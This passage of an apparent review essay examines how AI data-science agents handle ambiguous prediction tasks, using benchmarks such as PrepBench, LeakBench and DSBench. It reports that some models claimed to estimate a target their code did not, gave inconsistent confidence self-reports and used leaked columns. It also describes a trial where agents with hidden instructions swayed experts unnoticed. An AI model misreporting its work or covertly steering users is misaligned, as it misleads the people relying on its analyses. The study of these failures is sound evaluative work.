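The correction also has drawbacks. The 60% figure is based on 100 children instead of 1,000, and it assumes ignorability, which no one can verify from the records alone. For example, workers may have closed those 100 cases because they heard by phone that a grandmother had moved in, without recording it in the database. The closed cases would then be the safer ones, and 60% would understate the risk for everyone else in the group.

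The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose that last October the owner phoned the big summer spenders who had stopped buying, and most of them came back. A model trained on those records would treat customers like Karim as loyal and put them near the bottom of the list, so the owner would stop phoning them. An agent can correct for the calls if the database records them, but otherwise it can find out about them only by asking.

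### Testing whether models notice

Other benchmarks test how models set up an analysis. For example, StatFormBench tests whether models identify the type of statistical task, and BLADE compares their choices with experts'. Zhang and Coston tested decision dependency specifically, in three settings.

| Setting | Past decision | Recorded outcome | Share who got the intervention | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
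| Child welfare | open an investigation | re-referral within six months | about 51% | synthetic |
| Healthcare | enrol in care management | healthcare cost | 0.9% | synthetic, from the 2019 study |
| Employment | enrol in job training | later earnings | 9.9% | real, from a job-training trial and a comparison group |

In each setting, the intended target was the outcome without the intervention. Each model received a single message with a short description of the dataset, an explanation of every column and ten sample rows. The child-welfare message asked for a predictive model for re_referred, the column that records re-referrals, to help find children at high risk and "inform future screening decisions". The column explanations stated that families with an open case had received services. The seven versions of the prompt then differed in what they added:

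- nothing (no hint);
- a plain-language account of how the agency would use the predictions and how its decisions might affect outcomes, in three versions that left the target implicit, stated it briefly or spelled it out;
- the target in mathematical notation, with an instruction to assume ignorability;
- an instruction to train only on people who did not get the intervention, with the reason;
- the previous two combined (full specification).

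Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 (GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and five newer ones in late September (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5). They sent each prompt to each model 30 times for every dataset. With two versions of the child-welfare data, this produced 9,240 responses.

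A response counted as *target-aligned* if its code used any of the three methods described above. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses, and one of the researchers checked samples by hand. The two agreed on the code almost every time, including 104 of 105 responses in the main sample from newer models, and somewhat less often on the explanations. Nobody ran the code. The models answered once, without tools, so an agent that could explore the data might do better or worse.

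The table gives the percentage of responses that were target-aligned. The child-welfare figures are for the simpler version of the data.

| Prompt | Older: child welfare | Older: healthcare | Older: employment | Newer: child welfare | Newer: healthcare | Newer: employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Context, target implicit | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
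| Context, target stated briefly | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Context, target spelled out | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Notation and assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training procedure | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Full specification | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All the models could write the right code, but most didn't without a hint. A user's chances depend heavily on which model they use, because the models differ in ways that the averages don't show. Of the 34 correct child-welfare responses from the newer models without a hint, 24 came from Opus 5.5, seven from Fable 5.1 and three from GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 got none right in 30 attempts each. Among the older models, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 29 of the 36 correct employment responses. With the first context prompt, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 were right in 89 of 90 child-welfare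 responses, and the other three older models were right in 2 of 90.

### Why employment was easier

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because that dataset was in their training data, although the researchers had renamed columns and altered values to make it harder to recognise. Economists have used the dataset for decades to study how to estimate a programme's effects, so texts about it also discuss this problem.

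This explanation could still hold even though the newer models named original sources or related studies more often in healthcare, where models did worst. A text search found such names in 26.3% of their healthcare responses and only 1.6% of their employment responses. But the well-known finding about the healthcare data is that cost is a poor proxy for need, and recalling it would warn a model about the proxy, not about decision dependency. A model can also absorb the habits of a literature without naming anything in it, and job training is a textbook example of an intervention.

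The healthcare failures may also matter less than one would think from the 2% figure. Only 0.9% of patients were in the programme. Even if enrolment halved a patient's cost, ignoring it would lower the average prediction by less than half of one percent, by the formula above. The error could be much larger for the sickest patients, if the programme enrolled many of them, but it would be negligible for most people. In the child-welfare data, by contrast, the agency had opened about half the cases, and opening a case cut the risk from 30% to 10% on average, so the overall recorded rate is about 10 points too low.

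### How much a plain description helped

With the context prompts, the newer models were right in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. Zhang and Coston conclude that for these models and datasets, describing the practical setting seems to be enough, without formal notation. That would help people like the shop owner, who can describe how they will use a list but have never heard of ignorability.

But the context prompt included more than a normal description of the setting. It stated the predictive model's purpose, but also that outcomes might differ between opened and closed cases because "screening may have protective effects". It also allowed the LLM to use the screening column in training, as long as the final model didn't require it. A user who wrote this would already have noticed the problem. The no-hint prompt also stated the purpose, in fewer words, and it mostly failed. So the experiment shows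 that a hint in plain English is enough for newer LLMs, but not that a user's account of the decision alone would be. Testing that would have required a prompt that explained the purpose at length and left out the protective effects.

The newer models named assumptions less often when the prompt was more technical. When told to train on untreated cases, all of these models complied, but only 36% of their child-welfare responses named any of the method's assumptions. With the first context prompt, where they had to find a method themselves, 133 of the 139 responses eligible for this measure named at least one. Perhaps the models treated the instruction as a sign that the user had already considered the assumptions, but a user who copied it from a guide may need the warning most.

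### Noticing the problem and not fixing it

Without a hint, many of the newer models' responses explained the problem correctly but included code that didn't address it. This happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. GPT-6 Astra described the problem in 28 of its 30 child-welfare responses and fixed it in none. So the low scores in child welfare were mostly not caused by a failure to identify the problem.

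Many of these responses included an explicit warning about this. One explained that the model predicted outcomes under the "historical mix of enrollment and non-enrollment" and did not estimate earnings without training. Among the responses that acknowledged the problem without fixing it, 63 of 86 in child welfare, 25 of 60 in healthcare and all 21 in employment included such a warning. Warnings were more common here than on Ambig-DS, where agents almost never flagged an assumption, though an agent that can run its code for an hour may write a less careful final summary than a model that answers once.

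A few responses were misleading. With the context prompts, 8.1% of the older models' responses claimed to estimate the intended target when the code didn't, or described their code wrongly, compared with 0.15% of the newer models' responses. The older models' rate was lower without a hint, at 3.8%, probably because a model is less likely to claim to estimate a target that the prompt doesn't hint at.

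Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check. In a follow-up with the older models, Zhang and Coston asked each one how confident it was that its choice of training data avoided the distortion. They asked for a percentage in one version of the question and a category such as "somewhat confident" in the other, and in both the model could answer that it had made no attempt. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model said it had made no attempt when asked for a percentage, but gave a level of confidence for the same code when asked for a category.

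### Didn't the user ask for exactly that?

The no-hint prompt asked for a model of re_referred. An agent that built one arguably followed the instructions, so it seems unfair to count that as an error. E[Y|X] is also the right target for some purposes. If the agency wanted to forecast repeat calls for next year's staffing, and didn't plan to change how it screened cases, it would want to predict the recorded outcome, including the effect of its own help.

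But the prompt also gave the purpose, to inform screening decisions. A prediction that already assumes the usual help is no use for deciding whether to help a child. When the named column and the stated purpose conflict, the column is more likely to be wrong, because people pick from the columns available and usually have a clearer idea of their purpose. An agent could work this out from the request and the column descriptions, without asking anyone.

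The exact target that the scoring required is harder to defend. Zhang and Coston note that employment services can direct training either to the people with the worst prospects or to those who would gain most from it, and they assumed the first. These targets can conflict. Suppose a phone call lowers one kind of customer's chance of leaving a shop from 80% to 78%, and another kind's from 50% to 20%. The first kind is at greater risk, but the owner would keep more customers by calling the second. A request to "inform future decisions" fits both targets, so it may be underspecified even for an agent that understands decision dependency perfectly.

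A fairer standard would also accept a response that predicted the named column but warned the user that its prediction wasn't the risk without intervention. The table shows the results under that standard for the newer models' 150 responses in each setting without a hint.

| Setting | Intended target | Other target, with explicit warning | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 34 (23%) | 63 (42%) | 53 (35%) |
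| Healthcare | 3 (2%) | 25 (17%) | 122 (81%) |
| Employment | 117 (78%) | 21 (14%) | 12 (8%) |

This helps the models a good deal in child welfare, where about two thirds of responses now pass, but it barely changes the results in healthcare. Some "neither" responses mentioned the problem in vaguer terms, including 23 in child welfare and 35 in healthcare.

But a warning is only useful if the reader acts on it. An expert who reads that the predictions reflect past screening practice will know to ask for a different model, but a hotline manager may take the warning for boilerplate because the response also contains working code and a ranking of children by risk. With little extra work, the agent could have fit the second model too and shown where the two rankings differed.

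### Whether an expert would catch it

The usual safeguard is a person who reviews the analysis. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that an agent does the coding and calculation while the expert still decides what to measure. Anthropic researchers tested this assumption in a randomised trial, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) contains the full report.

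They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with problems like decision dependency. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative ran an advisory service for farms, and the analyst had to estimate how much it helped and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or close it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices they faced on the way:

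- measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost;
- use one of two statistical methods to compare farms;
- assess the effect for all member farms or only for those enrolled;
- weight farms equally or by how much they produce.

The first of these is a choice of target, and the third is a choice of entities. Both options were defensible in every case. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip for each choice determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

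The analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no influence. Zhang and Coston put the figure at 92% for the choice of outcome measure. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that when analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. More often, they had not taken a position. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

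The coin flip had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, raising the chance of a match by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But it may have influenced the recommendation indirectly through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides on those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

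The analysts' explanations of their choices showed little of this. 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who read those explanations would conclude that an expert had weighed the options.

Following the agent may have been sensible. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and when either option is defensible, accepting a reasonable suggestion saves time. Working with the agent may also have improved their analyses. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If the analysts weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI, part of that gap may come from differences between the two groups.

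The trial also didn't test what happens when the agent favours a bad option. An expert in causal inference might well object to a model trained on everyone's recorded outcomes, so we can't assume that 86% of such experts would accept it. The trial's agents also had instructions to argue for one side, which the shop's agent would not have. However, an agent usually has a preference anyway. When the researchers ran it with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many organisations use the same model, they could all choose the same target and mistake this for agreement among experts.

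*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) offers some evidence on bad options. In the study, 20 professionals did the same data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions, which matters here because the shop owner will probably delegate everything. People with more expertise tended to break the task into parts and check the agent's output, and finished less of the test. The study was small and the participants chose how much to delegate, so the weaker ones may have delegated more.

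Cornelißen points out that reviewers who look only for errors will miss a choice between two defensible targets, because neither is an error. Reviewers can find decision dependency in the code. Zhang and Coston recommend checking which columns the code uses for the outcome and the past decision, which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it produces predictions. They haven't tested whether this advice helps, and it assumes a reviewer who can read code. Cornelißen suggests that users write down which way they lean before they prompt the agent. This should help people who have a view, though analysts who already had one still gave it up most of the time when the agent disagreed.

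## Finding and preparing data the request does not describe

Zhang and Coston's prompts described a single table and explained every column, and TopBench also gives its agents the right table. The shop's agent instead gets a whole database, which it has to turn into one training table before it can train a model. Many of the choices it makes in doing so also determine what the model predicts and for whom.

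### Tables, rows and columns

Suppose the shop changed its website software in 2024 and left the older orders in a separate table. An agent that reads only the new table will treat a ten-year customer as new. Reading every table isn't safe either, because some may hold test data or old copies. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) describes the goal as a set of sources that is sufficient and minimal. Ordinary search often fails to find such a set because it ranks each source separately. If a task needs two quantities from two tables, the search may return several good sources for the first quantity and none for the second.

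The agent must then decide which rows to use. The customers table may include staff test accounts and a café that buys wholesale. If the shop deletes accounts on request, the table will also lack the customers who left most decisively, so the agent can't learn from them.

Duplicate customer records can change the labels. Suppose Ruth placed her summer orders through her account and her November and December orders as a guest, with her name spelled differently. If the agent doesn't connect the two records, her account has no later orders, and its label for "no order in 90 days" changes from no to yes.

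Some columns are unsafe to use because databases often keep only the latest value. If the shop updates a "total spent" column after every sale, a training row with an anchor time of 1 October 2025 will include a year of later spending, which is leakage. The agent can't tell this from the column's name, but it could find out by adding up the orders before the anchor time and comparing the sum with the column's value.

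### One patient, four training tables

In *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014) studied whether patients with diabetes returned to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Their data contained 101,766 stays. They kept only each patient's first stay, because their statistical method assumed independent rows, and removed stays that ended in death or discharge to a hospice. These steps removed 31% of the stays, leaving 69,984.

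*Hospital Readmission Risk and Risk Factors*, a study of diabetic patients at a Boston hospital, used another rule, merging two stays if the patient returned within eight hours so that a transfer within the hospital would not count as a readmission.

To see what such rules do, take an invented patient with four stays:

1. The patient leaves at 2 pm on 3 March.
2. The patient returns at 6 pm that day and leaves on 8 March.
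3. The patient returns on 20 June and leaves on 25 June.
4. The patient returns on 10 July and dies on 14 July.

The table applies the rules one after another. Each label records whether the patient came back within 30 days.

| Rule | Rows left | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | yes, no, yes, no |
| Merge stays less than eight hours apart | 3 | no, yes, no |
| Then drop stays that end in death | 2 | no, yes |
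| Then keep only the first stay | 1 | no |

A patient who left in June and returned 15 days later ends up as a single row labelled "not readmitted". The order of the steps also matters, because if the agent deleted the July stay before assigning labels, the June stay's label would change from "readmitted" to "not readmitted".

An agent could work out some of this itself. A patient who has died can't be readmitted, so it makes no sense to count that stay as a success. But whether to keep a patient's later stays depends on how the hospital will use the model. One row per patient suited Strack and colleagues, who wanted to know how a blood test related to readmission. A hospital that wants a risk score at every discharge would need the later stays, because those belong to the patients who keep coming back.

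Missing values need similar care. Strack and colleagues excluded patients' weight, which was missing in 97% of cases, but kept the doctor's specialty, which was missing in 47%, by treating "missing" as a category. They studied HbA1c, a blood test that measures how well a patient's blood sugar has been controlled. Doctors ordered it in only 18.4% of hospital stays, and readmission was slightly less common when they did (8.7% against 9.4%), regardless of the result. An agent that filled the blanks with an average result would erase the distinction between patients who were tested and those who were not.

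Reasonable choices like these can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate, but let them decide how to clean the data, handle missing values and build the statistical model. In one task, on television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive even among runs that passed an automated audit. It's also hard to list every choice in advance. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from such analyses fell outside their list of categories.

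Those agents were testing hypotheses, but a prediction agent's own test scores may also fail to reveal preparation mistakes. If Ruth's two records are separate in the training rows, they will be separate in the test rows too.

### PrepBench

*PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents prepare tables from ordinary instructions. Its 306 tasks, which cover 829 tables, are adapted from weekly practice challenges for users of Tableau Prep, a commercial data tool. Each task takes 3 to 18 steps.

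One of the paper's examples asks for the average conference registration fee by quarter and track. In the data, "Jagadish" pays 200 and "JAGADISH" pays 250 two days later. The instructions don't mention duplicates. The average for research registrations that quarter is 250 if the agent keeps the later record, 200 if it keeps the earlier one, and 225 if it keeps both.

Of the ambiguities in the benchmark, 48.5% concern edge cases, such as an order that matches two pricing rules. Another 34.7% involve undefined concepts, such as "high-value customers". The remaining 16.8% concern which column or table the user means. Agents were worst at spotting unclear links between tables, because they often assumed they knew which columns to match.

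PrepBench tests three abilities separately: resolving unclear instructions by asking questions, writing correct code from clear instructions, and turning finished code into a diagram of steps that a non-programmer can check. To test question-asking, it lets the agent question a simulated user, a language model given a list of the ambiguities and their intended resolutions. The simulated user answers specific questions but not requests for the finished table. To test code-writing, PrepBench gives the agent a rewritten request with the ambiguities removed.

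The table shows how often the agent's code produced exactly the right output. The first column is approximate because it comes from rounded differences.

| Model | Original request, no questions | Original request, questions allowed | Clear request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | about 30% | 54.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 25% | 53.3% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 24% | 52.0% | 70.3% |
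| GPT-4o | about 13% | 16.7% | 39.5% |

By asking questions, GPT-5.1-Codex recovered a little under half of the performance it lost to ambiguity. The quality of the questions mattered more than their number. DevStral 2, a weaker model, used more than 95% of its question allowance and gained 20 points, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% and gained 25.

The 85.3% probably overstates how well GPT-5.1-Codex does, because Xu and colleagues used that model to check whether each rewritten request was clear enough. But every other model also scored 27 to 50 points higher with clear requests. Some of the ambiguities are minor, such as whether to write a quarter as "2024Q1".

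Some problems remained even with clear instructions, because tables can contain irregular values that a small sample doesn't show. Letting agents scan the full tables beforehand raised GPT-5.1-Codex's accuracy by 10 points, but it did little for several models and made the two weakest slightly worse. The diagrams were harder. GPT-5.1-Codex turned correct code into a working diagram 67.7% of the time, and went from the original request to a correct diagram in 34.6% of tasks.

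PrepBench shows that agents often guess wrongly about how to prepare data, but nobody trained a model on the tables they prepared, so we don't know how many of the wrong guesses would have changed a prediction.

### Asking an agent to look for hazards

Suppose a file lists the members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with all of a day's members in one cell. An agent that took only the first name from each cell would produce a normal-looking table of returns for one company. Chen and Arifuzzaman use this example in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* to ask whether agents fail silently because they can't spot such hazards or because nothing prompts them to look. The second would be a problem of *elicitation*, meaning that the model has an ability its instructions don't bring out.

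Their benchmark has 33 task versions over ten datasets. It scores the prepared data separately from whether the agent warned about the hazards in it. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 alone and then in a four-stage loop. In the loop, the model first writes a plan listing its goals, the likely input files and the points its answer should cover. It gets no information about the specific hazards for this plan. It then does the work, checks the answer, and either tries again or refers the problem to a human. They also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, without the loop.

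| Set-up | Mean score | Share of hazards reported | Tasks passed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 0.71 | 0.74 | 46% | 0.32 million |
| Haiku 4.5 with the loop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 62% | 0.37 million |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.82 | 0.85 | 67% | 0.50 million |

Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that a model reads or writes. At list prices, Haiku with the loop cost about a quarter as much per task as Sonnet, mostly because each Haiku token costs a third as much. Sonnet passed slightly more tasks outright.

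Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure in data preparation is substantially an elicitation problem. The best evidence is that Haiku reported more of the hazards that the prompt hadn't mentioned, 74% compared with 57%. The gain in score is weaker evidence because 48% of it came from accepting answers that Haiku had wrapped in an extra layer of formatting. They attribute 57% of the gain to planning and only 6% to checking and retrying. The shares add up to more than 100% because the loop lowered scores on some tasks. The formatting fix may also have raised the reporting rate, but they couldn't use the saved outputs to measure this effect separately.

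Even with the loop, Haiku missed about a quarter of the unmentioned hazards, and two weaker models did no better with it. Planning therefore seems to help models that are already fairly capable. As with PrepBench, the tasks end with prepared data and a written answer, so the study doesn't show whether planning leads to better predictions.

### AvalancheBench

In *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents had to recover facts that no column recorded. Its 58 questions cover three business briefs, on customer reviews, travel advertising and customer support. The data include text, images and documents as well as tables. The researchers generated everything from a hidden description of each business, so they know the right answers.

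The travel brief includes the question of whether polished adverts get more clicks than natural-looking photos. A direct comparison favours the polished ones by 8.35%. But the agency used polished images more often for popular subjects, such as festivals, and in the hidden description polish has no direct effect on clicks. Comparing only images of the same subject shrinks the gap to 3.88%. The agent has to look at the pictures to make this comparison, because the tables don't record the images' subjects.

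The best of five combinations of model and agent software scored 0.82 out of 1, and the worst 0.67. Misread requirements accounted for 51.5% of the points lost in the four combinations that Kłeczek and colleagues analysed. For example, one agent correctly identified June to September as the peak of a product defect, then compared sales from April to September when the next question asked about the peak. Agents also lost 22.8% of the lost points by using shortcuts such as keyword matching where they needed to understand the content. Mistakes also carried over between questions, and 29% of the lost points came from questions that reused another question's result.

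These misreadings differ from most of the gaps in PrepBench because the agents could have worked out what was wanted. Kłeczek and colleagues checked that each question had only one right answer given the data and the rest of the brief. By contrast, an agent can't work out which of Jagadish's payments to keep. The 51.5% may be somewhat high, though, because the analysis assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and interpretation comes first.

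AvalancheBench covers business analysis, and its scores don't measure predictive modelling.

### When the agent does train a model

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng et al., 2026) comes closer to prediction because one of its three benchmarks includes machine-learning tasks. The paper examines 580 runs in which the agent DS-STAR scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent produced a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. The most common silent error was choosing the wrong scope or selection of data.

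Finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. On a benchmark that requires agents to search large collections, supplying the correct files raised DS-STAR's score from 0.48 to 0.58. Yan and colleagues built a system that checks each operation against the data. For example, it rejects a filter for "United States" when the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". Among delivered answers, the system cut errors in transforming data from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors of scope or selection only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The second drop was probably smaller because checking operations against the data can't detect that the user meant a different group of customers.

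*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers only predictive modelling and tests whether agents use columns that won't be available when the prediction is made. The agents had to predict which patients would die in hospital. The main experiment used synthetic records that included the length of the stay, the procedures performed and any complications that arose after admission.

GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each used columns recorded after admission in all ten runs when the instructions asked only for the highest AUROC and gave no prediction time. Neither used them in any of ten runs when the instructions said to predict at admission and use nothing later. A Claude Fable 5.1 run avoided these columns under both instructions. The explicit instruction worked less well on older models, where DeepSeek V3 still used the columns in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4o in four.

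The problem barely showed in AUROC. On real records of 430,731 admissions, with predictions made 24 hours after admission, late columns raised AUROC by only 0.07 but raised AUPRC, which is more sensitive to how well a model picks out rare cases, by 0.38.

Only the user could have supplied the exact anchor time. If doctors wanted an updated risk every day, the previous day's procedures would be legitimate inputs. But nobody knows the final length of a stay until the patient has left or died, which is too late for the prediction to be useful, so an agent could have excluded that column without asking.

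The main result comes from ten runs per model on one synthetic task, and independent clinicians haven't yet validated Bao and colleagues' rules. Still, the change after one added sentence suggests that these newer models can recognise late columns once they have a date to check them against. The shop owner's "before the holidays" doesn't give a date, so the agent would have to choose an anchor time before it could see what was wrong with "total spent".

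## What training and benchmarks teach agents about choosing a task

The newer agents in LeakBench avoided late columns once the instructions gave a prediction time, but they did not set one themselves. A common explanation for failures like this is that agents lack practice. On this view, researchers train and test agents on tasks that already include a target and a metric, so agents earn rewards for carrying out tasks and never learn to question or construct them. There is good evidence that benchmarks supply the task, but much less evidence that this causes the agents' behaviour.

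### What the benchmarks supply

The bike-rental forecast that Stoisser and colleagues made ambiguous comes from *DSBench* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which includes 74 modelling tasks built from Kaggle competitions. The original task statement covers every part of a prediction task. The table compares that statement with the shop owner's question, "Which customers should we worry about before the holidays?"

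| Part of the task | Bike-rental statement | Shop owner's question |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | every hour in the test file | customers, but not which ones |
| Target | total number of bikes rented, in a column called "count" | "worry" |
| Timing | learn from days 1–19 of each month, predict the remaining days | "before the holidays" |
| Usable inputs | only information available before the rental period | nothing |
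| Output form | a file with two columns, "datetime" and "count" | nothing |
| Evaluation objective | root mean squared logarithmic error, which penalises errors roughly by ratio | nothing |

In DSBench, the agent has to clean the data, choose inputs and fit a model, but it doesn't have to decide what the task is. The benchmark's descriptions average almost 700 words, compared with nine in the owner's question. Jing and colleagues also kept only competitions that came with a training file, a test file and a sample of the answer file.

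Other benchmarks select for clarity more explicitly. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 Kaggle competitions whose descriptions had to be free of major ambiguities about how to approach the problem. Agents are told that they will be graded on the stated metric and that their goal is the best possible score. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a prediction task as a training set, a test set and a metric. It leaves out ambiguous items from the older benchmarks it reuses, and accepts new Kaggle competitions only if their objectives are well specified.

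Benchmark designers have good reason to specify the task in advance, because they need a right answer to score against. Chan and colleagues also wanted to compare agents with the people who had entered the same competitions. The result is a fair test of modelling, but it leaves out the earlier work of choosing what to predict.

The pattern extends well beyond these three. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) surveyed evaluations of assistants and agents against a list of 16 data-science activities. It found that the evaluations focused on goal-oriented work, such as preparing data or building models for targets set in advance. Only a few emphasized open-ended work, such as interpreting what a client needs. Of the 15 evaluations of assistants in the paper's table, only one required the system to define the business problem, and none scored that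 step directly. Two scored a related skill, identifying business goals that data could serve.

Testini and colleagues also found that most evaluations either had a human dictate the steps or left the agent to work alone. Neither setup tests whether an agent knows when to consult someone. The survey predates Ambig-DS, which does test this.

Even a benchmark of plain-language requests can leave an agent little to decide. *Large Language Models for Predictive Analysis* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced PredictiQ, a set of 1,130 questions that openly ask for predictive analysis of 44 datasets. The data-science experts who wrote the questions were told to state a clear target, use unambiguous language and ask only one thing at a time. Unlike in TopBench, a model doesn't have to work out that a question calls for a prediction, and it seldom has to choose the target.

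Chen and colleagues scored each response from 0 to 4 on seven criteria, covering the explanation, the code and how well the two matched. The best model scored 24.11 out of 28, although 51% of its programs skipped steps such as handling missing values. "Functional correctness" measured only whether the code ran, and none of the criteria measured prediction accuracy. A program that predicted the wrong thing could therefore lose marks for relevance or usefulness and still get full marks for functional correctness.

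Some datasets are less tidy. Gomm and colleagues audited 15 table datasets and found few unambiguous queries. But if such a dataset accepts only one answer to an ambiguous question, an agent trained on it learns to guess what the question's writer meant. That prepares the agent little better for a case like the shop's.

### Benchmarks that score the choices themselves

A few benchmarks score how a model sets up an analysis. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 12 datasets, each with a research question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent has to decide which concepts matter (a player's physique, for example), how to measure them with the available columns (perhaps body mass index, from height and weight), and which statistical model to use.

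Because such questions have several defensible answers, Gu and colleagues recruited 11 experts to analyse the data independently and then judge one another's decisions. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for more options. The experts' agreement rate was 80% for concepts other experts had proposed and only 13% for those from GPT-4. The final benchmark has 536 accepted decisions and 188 multiple-choice questions.

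The best agent, using GPT-4o, scored 44.8 out of 100. The score combines precision, the share of an agent's choices that match an accepted decision, with coverage, the share of accepted decisions it finds over ten runs. Coverage was below 13% for statistical models and below 27% for measuring concepts with columns. Coverage understates how useful the agents would be to a user, because an agent that produced the same sound analysis ten times would have low coverage, and the shop owner needs only one good list. Precision matters more to the owner, but it was also low, at under 35% for statistical models and under 60% for measuring concepts. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

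A more recent benchmark, StatFormBench, comes closer to testing whether a model can turn a vague goal into a task. In *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 1,013 problems from five statistics textbooks and a library of data-science cases. For each problem, a model has to choose the type of statistical problem from 85 categories, then pick the relevant variables and assign their roles.

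Across the 14 models tested on StatFormBench, the highest accuracy in identifying the type of problem was 72.0%, and the highest overlap with the correct set of variables was 63.2%. No model was consistently best at both. More elaborate prompts gave limited or inconsistent gains, so poor instructions don't fully explain the errors. However, a textbook problem usually has an intended answer that a good student could work out, so the benchmark tests whether a model can infer a task but doesn't test whether it notices that a request fits several.

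People also find this work difficult, but they seem to make different mistakes. *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (2024) compared how humans and models chose columns and methods for statistical questions. The models mostly chose methods that didn't suit the data, while the humans mostly confused one type of statistical task with another. If lack of practice had left models unable to recognise the type of task, we would expect them to confuse task types more often.

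### Why guessing pays

The scoring rules of these benchmarks do favour finishing over asking. DSBench scores a modelling task as

max((*p* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*), 0),

where *p* is the agent's result, *b* is a baseline and *g* is the best known result. An agent that ends with a question has submitted no predictions, so it earns nothing.

Suppose two columns are equally likely to be the target, and an agent would score 0.8 with the right one and 0.15 with the wrong one, which is close to what Stoisser and colleagues observed. Guessing would score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.475 on average, while asking for clarification would score 0. Even a guess with a 90% chance of being wrong would score 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.215 on average, so training on this score would teach an agent never to stop and ask.

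The scoring can also omit rules that are part of the task. The bike-rental statement allows only information from before the rental period, but the score is based solely on the submitted counts, so an agent that used later data would lose no points and might gain some.

A benchmark score affects an agent's behaviour only if developers train on it or something like it. Companies publish little about the tasks they use to train their leading models, so most of the evidence here concerns tests, but two public training sets fit the explanation. Nie and colleagues had agents write 3,700 practice questions and solve them, then kept 2,000 examples. A language model judged, among other things, whether each question was "clearly-defined, unambiguous" and whether the answer agreed with a reference. *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a study of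 smaller models, also filtered its training examples by whether the answer was correct, and ended up with 5,613. A run that ended with a question to the user would presumably have failed either filter.

But both training sets rewarded more than working code. Nie and colleagues' judge also checked whether the code addressed the specific intent of the question, which teaches agents a little about interpretation.

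Agents also don't always behave as if they had learned to maximise their scores. On Nie and colleagues' harder Kaggle tasks, GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting made a valid submission 85.7% of the time but beat the median human entrant only 14.3% of the time. Agents settle for the first result that runs, which Nie and colleagues call a "simplicity bias", partly because technical obstacles push them towards easier methods. This looks more like the effect of rewarding agents for finishing than for doing well. Such agents may also keep their first reading of a request, but nobody has tested that connection.

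### Does the training cause the behaviour?

The best test would be to train copies of one model on different tasks and compare how they handle a vague request. Zhu and colleagues ran training comparisons for another purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models (trained them further on a small set of examples) and varied the number of steps in each example, the length of the reasoning, and the difficulty and variety of the problems.

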